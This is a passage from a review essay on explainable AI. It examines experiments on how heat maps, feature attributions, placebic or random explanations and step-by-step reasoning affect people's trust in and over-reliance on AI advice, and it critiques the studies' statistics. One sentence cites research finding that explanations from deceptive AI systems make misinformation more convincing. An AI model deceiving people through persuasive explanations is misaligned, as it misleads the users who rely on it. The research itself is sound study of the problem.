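| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sexes, doctors (laypeople) | Butterfly sexes, students (experts) | X-rays, students (laypeople) | X-rays, doctors (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right map instead of wrong, high score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
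| Right map instead of wrong, low score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| High score instead of low, right map | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High score instead of low, wrong map | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Experts clearly judged explanations by whether they matched what they already knew. Students and doctors both did the same with monarchs and viceroys, where a correct map raised ratings by 0.95 to 1.63 points and the score made no significant difference. Students did this as readily as doctors once they had learned to tell the two butterflies apart, so the habit seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from medical training.

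The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on the score, but only one of their four results for this is significant. Students judging X-rays hardly responded to the score (p = 0.15 with a right map and 0.68 with a wrong one), although one wrote that they had used it for the lungs because they couldn't tell whether the highlighted part was correct. The doctors, who supposedly ignored the score, gave X-ray models 0.82 points more for a high score when the map was right, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0026).

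The statistics also have some oddities. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36. They print the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014, and the asterisks they use to mark significance match the correct figure. At 0.0001, three of the eight significant results for experts would disappear, along with the only one for laypeople. They also say they kept answers only from laypeople who had misclassified all four images. Someone guessing between two labels would do that once in 16 times, yet the published test results imply that about 20 of the 22 doctors did so for butterfly sexes. Perhaps participants could also answer that they didn't know. There was also only one image for each combination, so an unusually clear or confusing picture could have influenced the ratings.

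Han and colleagues regard the experts' habit as a cognitive bias and write that laypeople correctly focus on faithfulness. They are at least partly right about the experts. When the score is high, it makes sense to judge the model by its map, because an accurate map of the wrong region reveals a fault in the model. But a score of 0.05 means the map describes the model badly, so it hardly matters which part of the lung it highlights. The doctors should have ignored both maps with low scores and judged those models by their stated accuracy, which was the same. Instead they rated the two models 1.11 points apart. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats".

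Their praise for laypeople is harder to accept. A high score is a reason to trust the explainer, but an explainer can accurately describe a bad model. As in the earlier illustration, a high score gives readers who can't tell good reasons from bad ones no grounds for more confidence in the output. The doctors who judged butterflies raised their ratings significantly for a high score only when the map highlighted the wrong part of the wing, which is when a high score should have counted against the model. They had transferred trust from the explainer to the system without being able to judge the explanation.

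Outside the experiment, people seldom get a score. If a bank printed one on its letters, the explainer's developers would probably have produced it, and customers would have to trust the score as well.

### Judging by cues

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a psychological model that fits the butterfly experiment. People can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they infer it from cues such as a test result, a heat map or a colleague's opinion. What they infer is the system's perceived trustworthiness, which may differ from its actual trustworthiness. The two match only if the available cues are relevant and the person detects them and uses them properly.

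This separates mistakes that can produce similar trust ratings. The students couldn't detect that a map highlighted the wrong part of a lung, and teaching them anatomy would solve that. The doctors could see the low score but gave it too little weight, so they would need to learn what the score means. Schlicker and colleagues' model doesn't predict how much weight people will give each cue; only experiments can establish that.

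On everyday subjects, most people know enough to judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they already know. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found experimentally that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans. Checking explanations against prior knowledge is a reasonable way to catch a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, but it will also make people wrongly lose trust in a model that works well by unfamiliar means.

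### Reasons without content

Some cues influence people although they carry almost no information. A placebic explanation, such as "We recommend this meal because our system selected it for you", has the form of a reason but no content. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues studied such reasons in requests between people. According to the summary in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people complied significantly more often when a request came with a reason, and it made little difference whether the reason was meaningful. When complying had more serious consequences, people paid attention, and an informative reason worked better than a nonsensical one.

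Eiband, Buschek and Krémer (2019) looked for the same effect in software, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group saw no explanations, one saw placebic ones and one saw real ones. Placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. Eiband and colleagues say only that this "may" be so, and they are right to be cautious, because with about ten people in each group they could easily have missed a real difference. Advice from a prototype also has few consequences, so Langer's participants probably wouldn't have paid much attention to it either.

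Professionals rely on weak cues too. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) cites a study of data scientists who used interpretability tools (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) and reports that some users may trust explanations too much, without fully understanding them, just because the tools are public, widely used and produce attractive charts. Popularity is some evidence of quality, since users would probably complain about a popular tool with obvious faults. But if most people choose a tool because others use it, later users add almost no evidence beyond that from the first few who tested it. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, one person's judgement of a system can become a cue for the next person's.

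Another weak cue is the feeling of having understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a device such as a zip works until they have to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found something similar with explanations based on SHAP. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers in unmoderated ones. People without technical training used explanations of individual predictions to form an idea of how the model worked in general, but their confidence in that idea fell when the researchers examined their understanding. A survey that only asks people whether an explanation helped them would record the higher confidence they had before being examined.

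Few experiments have measured whether people trust an explanation. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies of how people respond to AI systems. Seventeen included explanations, but only three of those measured how trustworthy people found the explanation, and only two studies varied how closely it matched the model.

### Noticing a false explanation

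Papenmeier and colleagues compared real explanations with random ones. Participants played a company's social media administrator and marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then did the task again with labels from a classifier. The researchers described the second set of tweets as "very similar", but it was the same set, so any changed answer was probably a response to the classifier.

The three classifiers were right 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time. Some participants saw each tweet with the four words that had strongly influenced the label in colour, some saw four randomly chosen words in colour, and the rest saw only the label. The 286 valid participants formed nine groups of about 32 people each.

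The researchers checked the explanations by giving each classifier only the coloured words. With the influential words, it chose the same label as for the full tweet at least 97 per cent of the time. With random words it did so 72 to 77 per cent of the time, where pure guessing would give 50. The random explanations were therefore poor but not empty. Afterwards, participants answered a 19-item questionnaire about trust, with these average scores out of 5:

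| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy had the largest effect on trust, and none of the explanations made up for the worst classifier's poor accuracy. When the classifier was 76 per cent accurate, showing random words as the explanation lowered trust significantly, so people had apparently noticed that something was wrong. People who saw random words also resisted this classifier more. When it made the same mistake they had, they corrected themselves 19 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who saw influential words and 5 per cent for those who saw no explanation.

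With the best classifier, people reported the same trust whether they saw influential or random words, but they behaved differently. Each person had only about one chance to abandon a right answer for a wrong label. Thirty-six per cent did so with influential words (about 11 people), 17 per cent with random words (about five) and 6 per cent with no explanation (about two). Papenmeier and colleagues call these behavioural results ambiguous and say that the measure needs validation. If the pattern is real, the random words made some people less willing to follow the classifier, even though they didn't report less trust in the questionnaire. The influential words, which were the faithful explanation, led to the most overreliance. People given no explanation reported the most trust but followed the wrong label least.

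Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the 76 per cent classifier's three or four mistakes made people more attentive. This would fit Langer's finding about requests with consequences. It would also mean that people examine explanations least carefully when a system has a good record, and so trust the explainer because they trust the system.

People reading tweets can see when a highlighted word has nothing to do with giving offence. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by showing 200 people jagged curves and asking them to predict whether an AI would label each one A or B. The simulated AI labelled a curve A if one short stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. Each curve had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a heat map over the curve, to know where to look. The map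 covered all of the right stretch for one group, and 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it for the others. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's label after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

People predicted 69 per cent of the labels with fully correct maps and 62.5 per cent in the 85 per cent group, a difference too uncertain to count as a real drop. The other two groups predicted 54 and 52.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and nobody in them got more than 75 per cent right. Yet 40 and 37 per cent of the people in these two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those who had seen correct maps. In all three groups with displaced maps, people's ratings of the explanations had little relation to how well they predicted.

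Many of these participants had practised with a faulty map, kept getting answers wrong, and still felt that they understood the AI. They may have blamed themselves for the errors. The task was hard even with correct maps. Only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't say whether the faulty maps distracted people or just didn't help. They also measured understanding rather than trust, but someone who can't tell that an explanation has failed to help has no reason to trust it less.

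False explanations can also mislead people about the subject itself. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at classifying birds with an AI's help, especially if they weren't experts. In another experiment, by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect explanations left people worse at recognising architectural styles on their own afterwards. Comparing an explanation with what they already know seems to give people some protection against this kind of error, but it can't protect a doctor from a map that highlights the right part of the lung when the model used something else.

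### Reading too much into a true explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from a correct explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if a single feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

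The interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt the applicant, what would happen if it increased, and how the applicant could reach a score of 50. None of the explanations provides the answers to all four questions. Participants rarely noticed this and usually answered by guessing how the explanation worked. All nine judged a feature's importance by the slope or shape of its curve. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change had mattered most, a mistake that Natarajan and colleagues warn about with recourse methods. Four thought that a negative weight in the feature attribution showed which way the applicant should change that feature, but the weight describes only what the current value contributed.

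Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because reading them correctly depends on technical details that the display doesn't show. Showing people all three explanations at once didn't reliably help. Some people chose a favourite and used it for every question, or took its apparent agreement with another explanation as proof that they had read it correctly. This is another reason to be cautious about agreement between explainers, since the person comparing them may have misread at least one.

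The researchers then tested 316 people online, showing each person either the feature attribution or the curves. They all answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answer to four of the questions, and for the other six the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only the feature attribution answered 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised just 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones, compared with 16.4 per cent for people who saw the curves.

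Two other groups had first practised with a chatbot, which they couldn't use during the test. One version told people when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. The full version also showed them another explanation that could answer it.

| Support during practice | Unanswerable questions recognised, feature attribution | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
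| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, so extra practice may account for some of the gain. The chatbots may also have taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. But people didn't choose it indiscriminately, because those who used the full version with the feature attribution also got more of the answerable questions right (about 80 per cent).

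Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand wouldn't have revealed the misreadings, because they were about the same with the chatbot as without it, even though people without it misread the explanations far more often. The misreadings also concerned things people wanted to know. The researchers, with help from a language model, classed 77.5 per cent of the questions put to the chatbots as going beyond the explanation on the screen.

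The chatbot relied on notes that Xuan and colleagues wrote about each method's purpose, workings and limits. These notes resemble the contracts that Natarajan and colleagues want developers to write, except that the chatbot told users about a limit when they were about to overstep it, so they didn't have to read a document beforehand. Even after practising with the full version, people responded to more than a third of the unanswerable questions as if the explanation had answered them.

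## The hiring experiment and the weight explanations give to wrong advice

People can make good or bad decisions whether or not they read an explanation correctly, so some experiments measure how explanations affect the decision itself. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate job applicants with help from an algorithm that badly underrated half of them. Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the algorithm's wrong scores than those who saw only the scores.

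### Six applicants for one job

Participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, they saw a CV and the algorithm's suitability score, from 0 to 100 per cent, and then gave their own rating on the same scale. Three scores were accurate (60, 60 and 50). The other three were 20, 30 and 20, for applicants whose true suitability was 60, 70 and 60. The paper describes these scores as 40 per cent too low, which means 40 points. Participants saw two blocks in random order, one with the accurate scores and one with the inaccurate scores.

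The "true" figures came from six graduate students of organisational psychology, who rated twelve applications. Hunsicker and colleagues kept the six applications whose ratings were closest to average and varied least between students. Six opinions are a weak standard of truth, and Benk and Sokol's objection to invented right answers applies here. But a figure that is off by 40 points is wrong by almost any measure.

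About half of the participants also saw a bar chart with each score, which showed how much five features supposedly counted for or against the applicant on a scale from −2 to 2. The features were work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English. The researchers made up both the scores and the charts, and for the wrong scores they moved the bars down by one or two points. One applicant had an above-average grade, fluent English and expert Office skills, but the chart showed his grade as a strong negative, his English as a negative and his Office skills as a slight positive. The chart therefore matched the wrong score, and anyone who compared it with the CV could see that it was wrong.

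### Surprise as a warning

Hunsicker and colleagues built the experiment around expectation violation, which occurs when a system's output differs from what a person thinks it should be. A recruiter reads a CV, forms a rough opinion and expects an accurate system to give a similar score. If the score is far lower, she is surprised and suspects an error. She then trusts the system less and moves her own rating away from its score. The same can happen if she sees the score before she reads the CV.

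In theory, an explanation should make this more likely. A score of 20 gives the recruiter little to check, but a bar marking fluent English as a weakness shows her which line of the CV to look at. Hunsicker and colleagues therefore predicted that explanations would make the wrong scores more surprising and so reduce trust in them.

Even leaving the explanations aside, participants clearly responded to the errors. The table shows averages across all participants, and the first three rows use a scale from 1 to 5.

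| | Accurate scores | Inaccurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| How competent the system seemed | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Trust in the algorithm | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the person's rating and the score (points) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

The wrong scores were so low that people almost certainly adjusted them upwards. If so, they rated these applicants about 50 on average, compared with a true average of 63. That would mean they corrected about two thirds of the error and still rated the applicants about 13 points too low.

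Hunsicker and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each effect passed through surprise. Surprise accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust and perceived competence, but for only 5.3 points of the 12.3-point increase in distance from the score. They suggest that the rest may come from anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. Anchoring can explain why the ratings stayed too low, but it should have made the distance smaller. It seems at least as likely that a single question didn't capture all of people's surprise.

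The model isn't proof that surprise lowered trust. Participants said how expected a score was only after giving their own rating, so some may have called it unexpected because they had just disagreed with it. The researchers also changed the model while writing the paper. In their preregistration, a public plan of the study, perceived competence linked accuracy to trust, but they replaced it with expectation violation. They explain the change openly, but a model chosen this late is weaker evidence than one planned in advance and supported by the data.

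### Closer to the wrong score

The prediction about explanations failed. Explanations didn't make wrong scores more surprising, and they hardly affected how much people said they trusted the algorithm or how competent they thought it was. But when the score was wrong, people's ratings stayed significantly closer to it if they had an explanation. When the score was right, their ratings were about equally close to it with or without one.

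The paper gives the averages for this comparison only in a chart. Its summary statistics don't fit together exactly, but they suggest a difference of roughly three to five points on the 100-point scale. The researchers found the effect in an exploratory analysis, although their preregistration had mentioned that explanations might convince people rather than help them understand. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the interaction between explanations and accuracy, but the test statistic beside it gives about 0.007. The result is still statistically significant, but another experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

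People had more room to move towards the wrong scores than towards the right ones. Someone who thinks an applicant deserves 60 can't move any closer to a score of 60, but can move 40 points closer to a score of 20. If explanations had moved everyone a tenth of the way towards the score, the effect would have been almost twice as large for the wrong scores. So explanations of wrong scores may be no more persuasive than explanations of right ones, although they do more damage when they persuade.

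Hunsicker and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations had this effect. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of a well-designed system, as they may have done with the placebic explanations in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app. Explanations can also make people feel that they understand. Participants who saw charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for the others, but were no better at detecting errors. The layout may also have contributed, because the chart appeared between the CV and the score. People saw the low bars first, which may have made the low score less surprising.

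The explanations changed reliance but barely changed reported trust, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect. Papenmeier and colleagues' most accurate tweet classifier produced a similar pattern, though with far fewer cases.

The experiment tested only one kind of explanation, and every error was large and in the same direction. Small errors, or scores that were too high, might produce different results. Only about 40 per cent of participants had experience as recruiters, but accounting for this didn't change the main findings. The data are from August and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so participants had less experience with software that produces fluent explanations. Hunsicker and colleagues also cite another personnel selection experiment, by Cecil and colleagues (2024), in which explainability didn't reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

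### Beer, books and law school questions

The concern that explanations increase overreliance owes much to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), who included Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of the designers of LIME. They noticed that in earlier experiments that had reported better decisions with explanations, the AI did better alone than people did with its help. For example, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51 per cent of the time by themselves and 75 per cent with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants would have done better by following the AI blindly, so the improvement doesn't show that explanations helped them judge its advice.

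Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They were testing whether explanations lead to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with about 100 in each group. Some workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same with 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87 per cent on beer reviews, 85 per cent on book reviews and 67 per cent on the LSAT. Workers earned a bonus for right answers, which gave them a reason not to follow the AI blindly.

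Everyone who got help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw reasons for the recommended answer, and others saw reasons for the two most likely answers. LIME highlighted influential words in the reviews, and one of the researchers wrote short explanations for the LSAT based on a preparation book.

In all three tasks, workers helped by the AI were more accurate than either the workers or the AI alone. With beer reviews, unassisted workers in the main study were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent, while workers who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent. Workers who also saw reasons for the recommendation reached 88 per cent. No type of explanation, including those written by a person, significantly improved accuracy in any task compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

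The overall accuracy figure hid two opposite effects. With beer reviews and LSAT questions, reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But with book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors on book reviews were on ones that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

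They also tried an adaptive version, which added reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate, since they still had to work out the right answer themselves. Even so, among people who answered LSAT questions, 63 per cent of those given adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

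Later work supports the finding that explanations add little to a recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by two of Bansal's co-authors, argues that explanations rarely enable complementary performance because they seldom let people verify the advice. In the hiring experiment, participants could have checked every bar against the CV, but the explanations still didn't help them, which suggests that difficulty verifying advice isn't the only obstacle.

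The evidence on overreliance is more mixed. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Participants were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it, but explanations did not noticeably improve accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction agreed with it 47 per cent of the time. Two kinds of explanation that marked visual concepts as relevant or irrelevant left this figure almost unchanged, at 48 and 45 per cent. With two others, which showed similar photos that the AI had classified in the same way, it rose to 63 and 69 per cent. Because the species look so much alike, laypeople may find it hard to tell from three photos of similar bees that the AI is wrong.

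### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions and examined chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They judged two cases without AI and then six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.

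The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased model, these maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

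Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

This resembles Ferrario and Loi's example of the dermatologist who overrules an AI because its map points away from the lesion. Here the maps pointed away from the lungs, but most of the harm remained. The maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped, but they almost certainly didn't undo the harm. Unlike the bar charts in the hiring experiment, the maps also didn't appear to make wrong advice more persuasive.

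Doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment were much harsher on models whose maps highlighted the wrong part of a lung. But their task was to assess the models, and the researchers had drawn the maps by hand. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients, so the model was only one of several sources of information. Sarah Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone may think the map is inaccurate and not realise that the model is estimating the patient's age.

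The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Later evidence also suggests that heat maps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but the further gain wasn't significant. The experiment didn't use a deliberately biased model, so Jabbour and colleagues' main finding still needs a direct replication.

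### What people learn from wrong explanations

In the hiring and X-ray experiments, the explanations matched the systems' errors. In Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment and Spitzer and colleagues' architecture experiment, the explanations were themselves incorrect. In the architecture experiment, harm appeared both while people had the AI's help and afterwards, when they worked alone.

Baer and colleagues point out that these experiments measured people's accuracy with an AI's help, so the harm may have come from changes in trust or reliance rather than from misunderstanding the model. This objection is fair for the bird experiment, but it applies less to the later part of the architecture experiment, because people no longer had an AI to rely on and had probably learned something false about the buildings.

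Correct explanations don't reliably have the opposite effect. After working with the AI, participants in Chiaburu and colleagues' study were no better at identifying bees on their own than before, whether or not they had seen explanations. They saw only ten pictures with the AI's help and may have been tired by the end, so this was a demanding test. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is more encouraging. It tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made, which addresses the person's mistake directly.

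Explanations can also be designed to deceive, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. This fits the bail experiment, in which misleading explanations led people to support a discriminatory model.

### Why trust can rise while decisions stay the same

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale in the same paper. Differences in explainability account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. The published figures imply that the true correlation ranges from almost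 zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others.

Atf and Lewis drew the 90 studies from 1,305 search results, excluding those that didn't report suitable statistics. Most of the 90 measured trust with questionnaires. If a questionnaire asks people how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both. That would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect. The correlation also can't show whether the systems deserved the trust.

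Decisions show no comparable gain. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes a meta-analysis that found only nine suitable experiments among hundreds of studies. On average, adding explanations to AI advice had no significant effect on accuracy in classification tasks. Nine experiments could easily miss a small benefit, but the result agrees with those for beer reviews, bees and brain scans.

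These findings are compatible, because people can accept more advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. Without explanations, people accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. They get 84 questions right, 72 by following good advice and 12 by rejecting bad advice. With explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. They accept 88 answers instead of 80, and a survey would probably record more trust. But they still get 84 questions right, 76 by following good advice and 8 by rejecting bad advice.

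For yes-or-no questions, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}}-(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here *p* is the share of questions that the AI gets right, and the other two terms are the increases in how often people accept right and wrong advice. In the example, 0.8 × 5 points and 0.2 × 20 points cancel out. If explanations made people accept both right and wrong advice 10 points more often, accuracy would rise by 6 points if the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, but wouldn't change if it were right half the time.

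An experiment's result therefore depends heavily on how many AI errors the researchers include. Pafla and colleagues had 136 people answer questions about short texts with help from an AI designed to be right half the time. People who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally did better. The group that saw words highlighted by a method called integrated gradients rated its explanations lowest for helpfulness and trust but had the highest average performance. Performance didn't differ significantly between groups, however. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that distrust helps when the AI is this inaccurate. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same sceptics might have done worst.

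### Where explanations helped

The formula also shows why some positive results are weaker than they look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit for clinicians, but all the advice in the study was correct, so *p* is 1 and any increase in acceptance counts as an improvement. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that later studies include AI errors.

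*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger positive result. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, all generated by the language model GPT-4. The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

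Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the control group. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63 per cent of cases if the explanation was correct and 80 per cent if it wasn't. They followed wrong diagnoses in the other two formats only 25 to 31 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because these percentages rest on few cases and the model made its errors on different cases in each format. It still suggests caution about lists of alternatives, even though they should in principle encourage doctors to consider more than one diagnosis.

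Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. The model diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning brought no significant improvement. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the model's help made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept. Radiologists with a real patient would have more information than a short description and a few images.

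The radiologists could compare each step with the scan and their own knowledge. Most crowd workers lack this expertise, but an explanation can help them too if it makes wrong advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that highlighting the AI's path through a maze reduced overreliance when the maze was hard.

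## The maze experiments and when people take the trouble to check

Vasconcelos et al. suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. When a law school question comes with a paragraph defending the AI's answer, checking the paragraph saves the reader little work, so she may as well work out the answer herself or accept the AI's. The researchers tested this idea with mazes because they could vary both the work of solving a maze and the work of checking an explanation.

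### Five studies with mazes

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and crowd workers had to pick the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

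| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze; highlighted path or no explanation | Lower with the path in hard mazes, no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Lower with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
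| 3 | 286, all but 31 from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the path made an error | Lower the more obvious the error |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer; path or no explanation | Lower with the larger bonus, and lower with the path |
| 5 | 76 | Size of maze; highlighted path or written directions | Not the aim (it measured what explanations were worth to people) |

In the hard mazes of Study 1, the highlighted path clearly helped. Vasconcelos et al. report a difference of 1.74, apparently in log-odds, which would mean that the odds of following a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the path. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the path also chose the right exit more often. For easy mazes, the estimate is too uncertain to show that the path made no difference, because it is compatible with odds five times as high either with or without the path.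 Vasconcelos et al. nevertheless count the result as support for their prediction of no difference.

The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the line, but readers had to trace them through the maze step by step. People who got them followed wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. Simply having an explanation therefore didn't seem to increase reliance, though it may have in the hiring experiment. The comparison between directions and line is slightly weaker because the researchers recruited the group with written directions separately instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other.

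In the most obvious version of the explanation in Study 3, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. It is also an odd kind of explanation, because a program that can colour the path from the wall onwards has already detected the error and could withhold the suggestion.

In Study 5, people chose between 100 credits for using an AI that gave only a suggestion and fewer credits for using one that also gave an explanation. The offer for the AI with explanations started at 50 credits and changed after each choice until it was close to the amount at which the person found the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. These sums are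 small, as 100 credits in a medium maze were worth 10 cents, but they show that people preferred the explanations that saved them more work.

The researchers turned to mazes after two studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages, with explanations that highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both early because there didn't appear to be a large effect. They think even the harder version, with five paragraphs, was too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed the text. This is plausible, but the published result still comes from a task chosen after another had failed. It establishes that explanations can reduce overreliance, as the paper's title claims, but doesn't show how often real tasks resemble a large maze.

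### Weighing effort against reward

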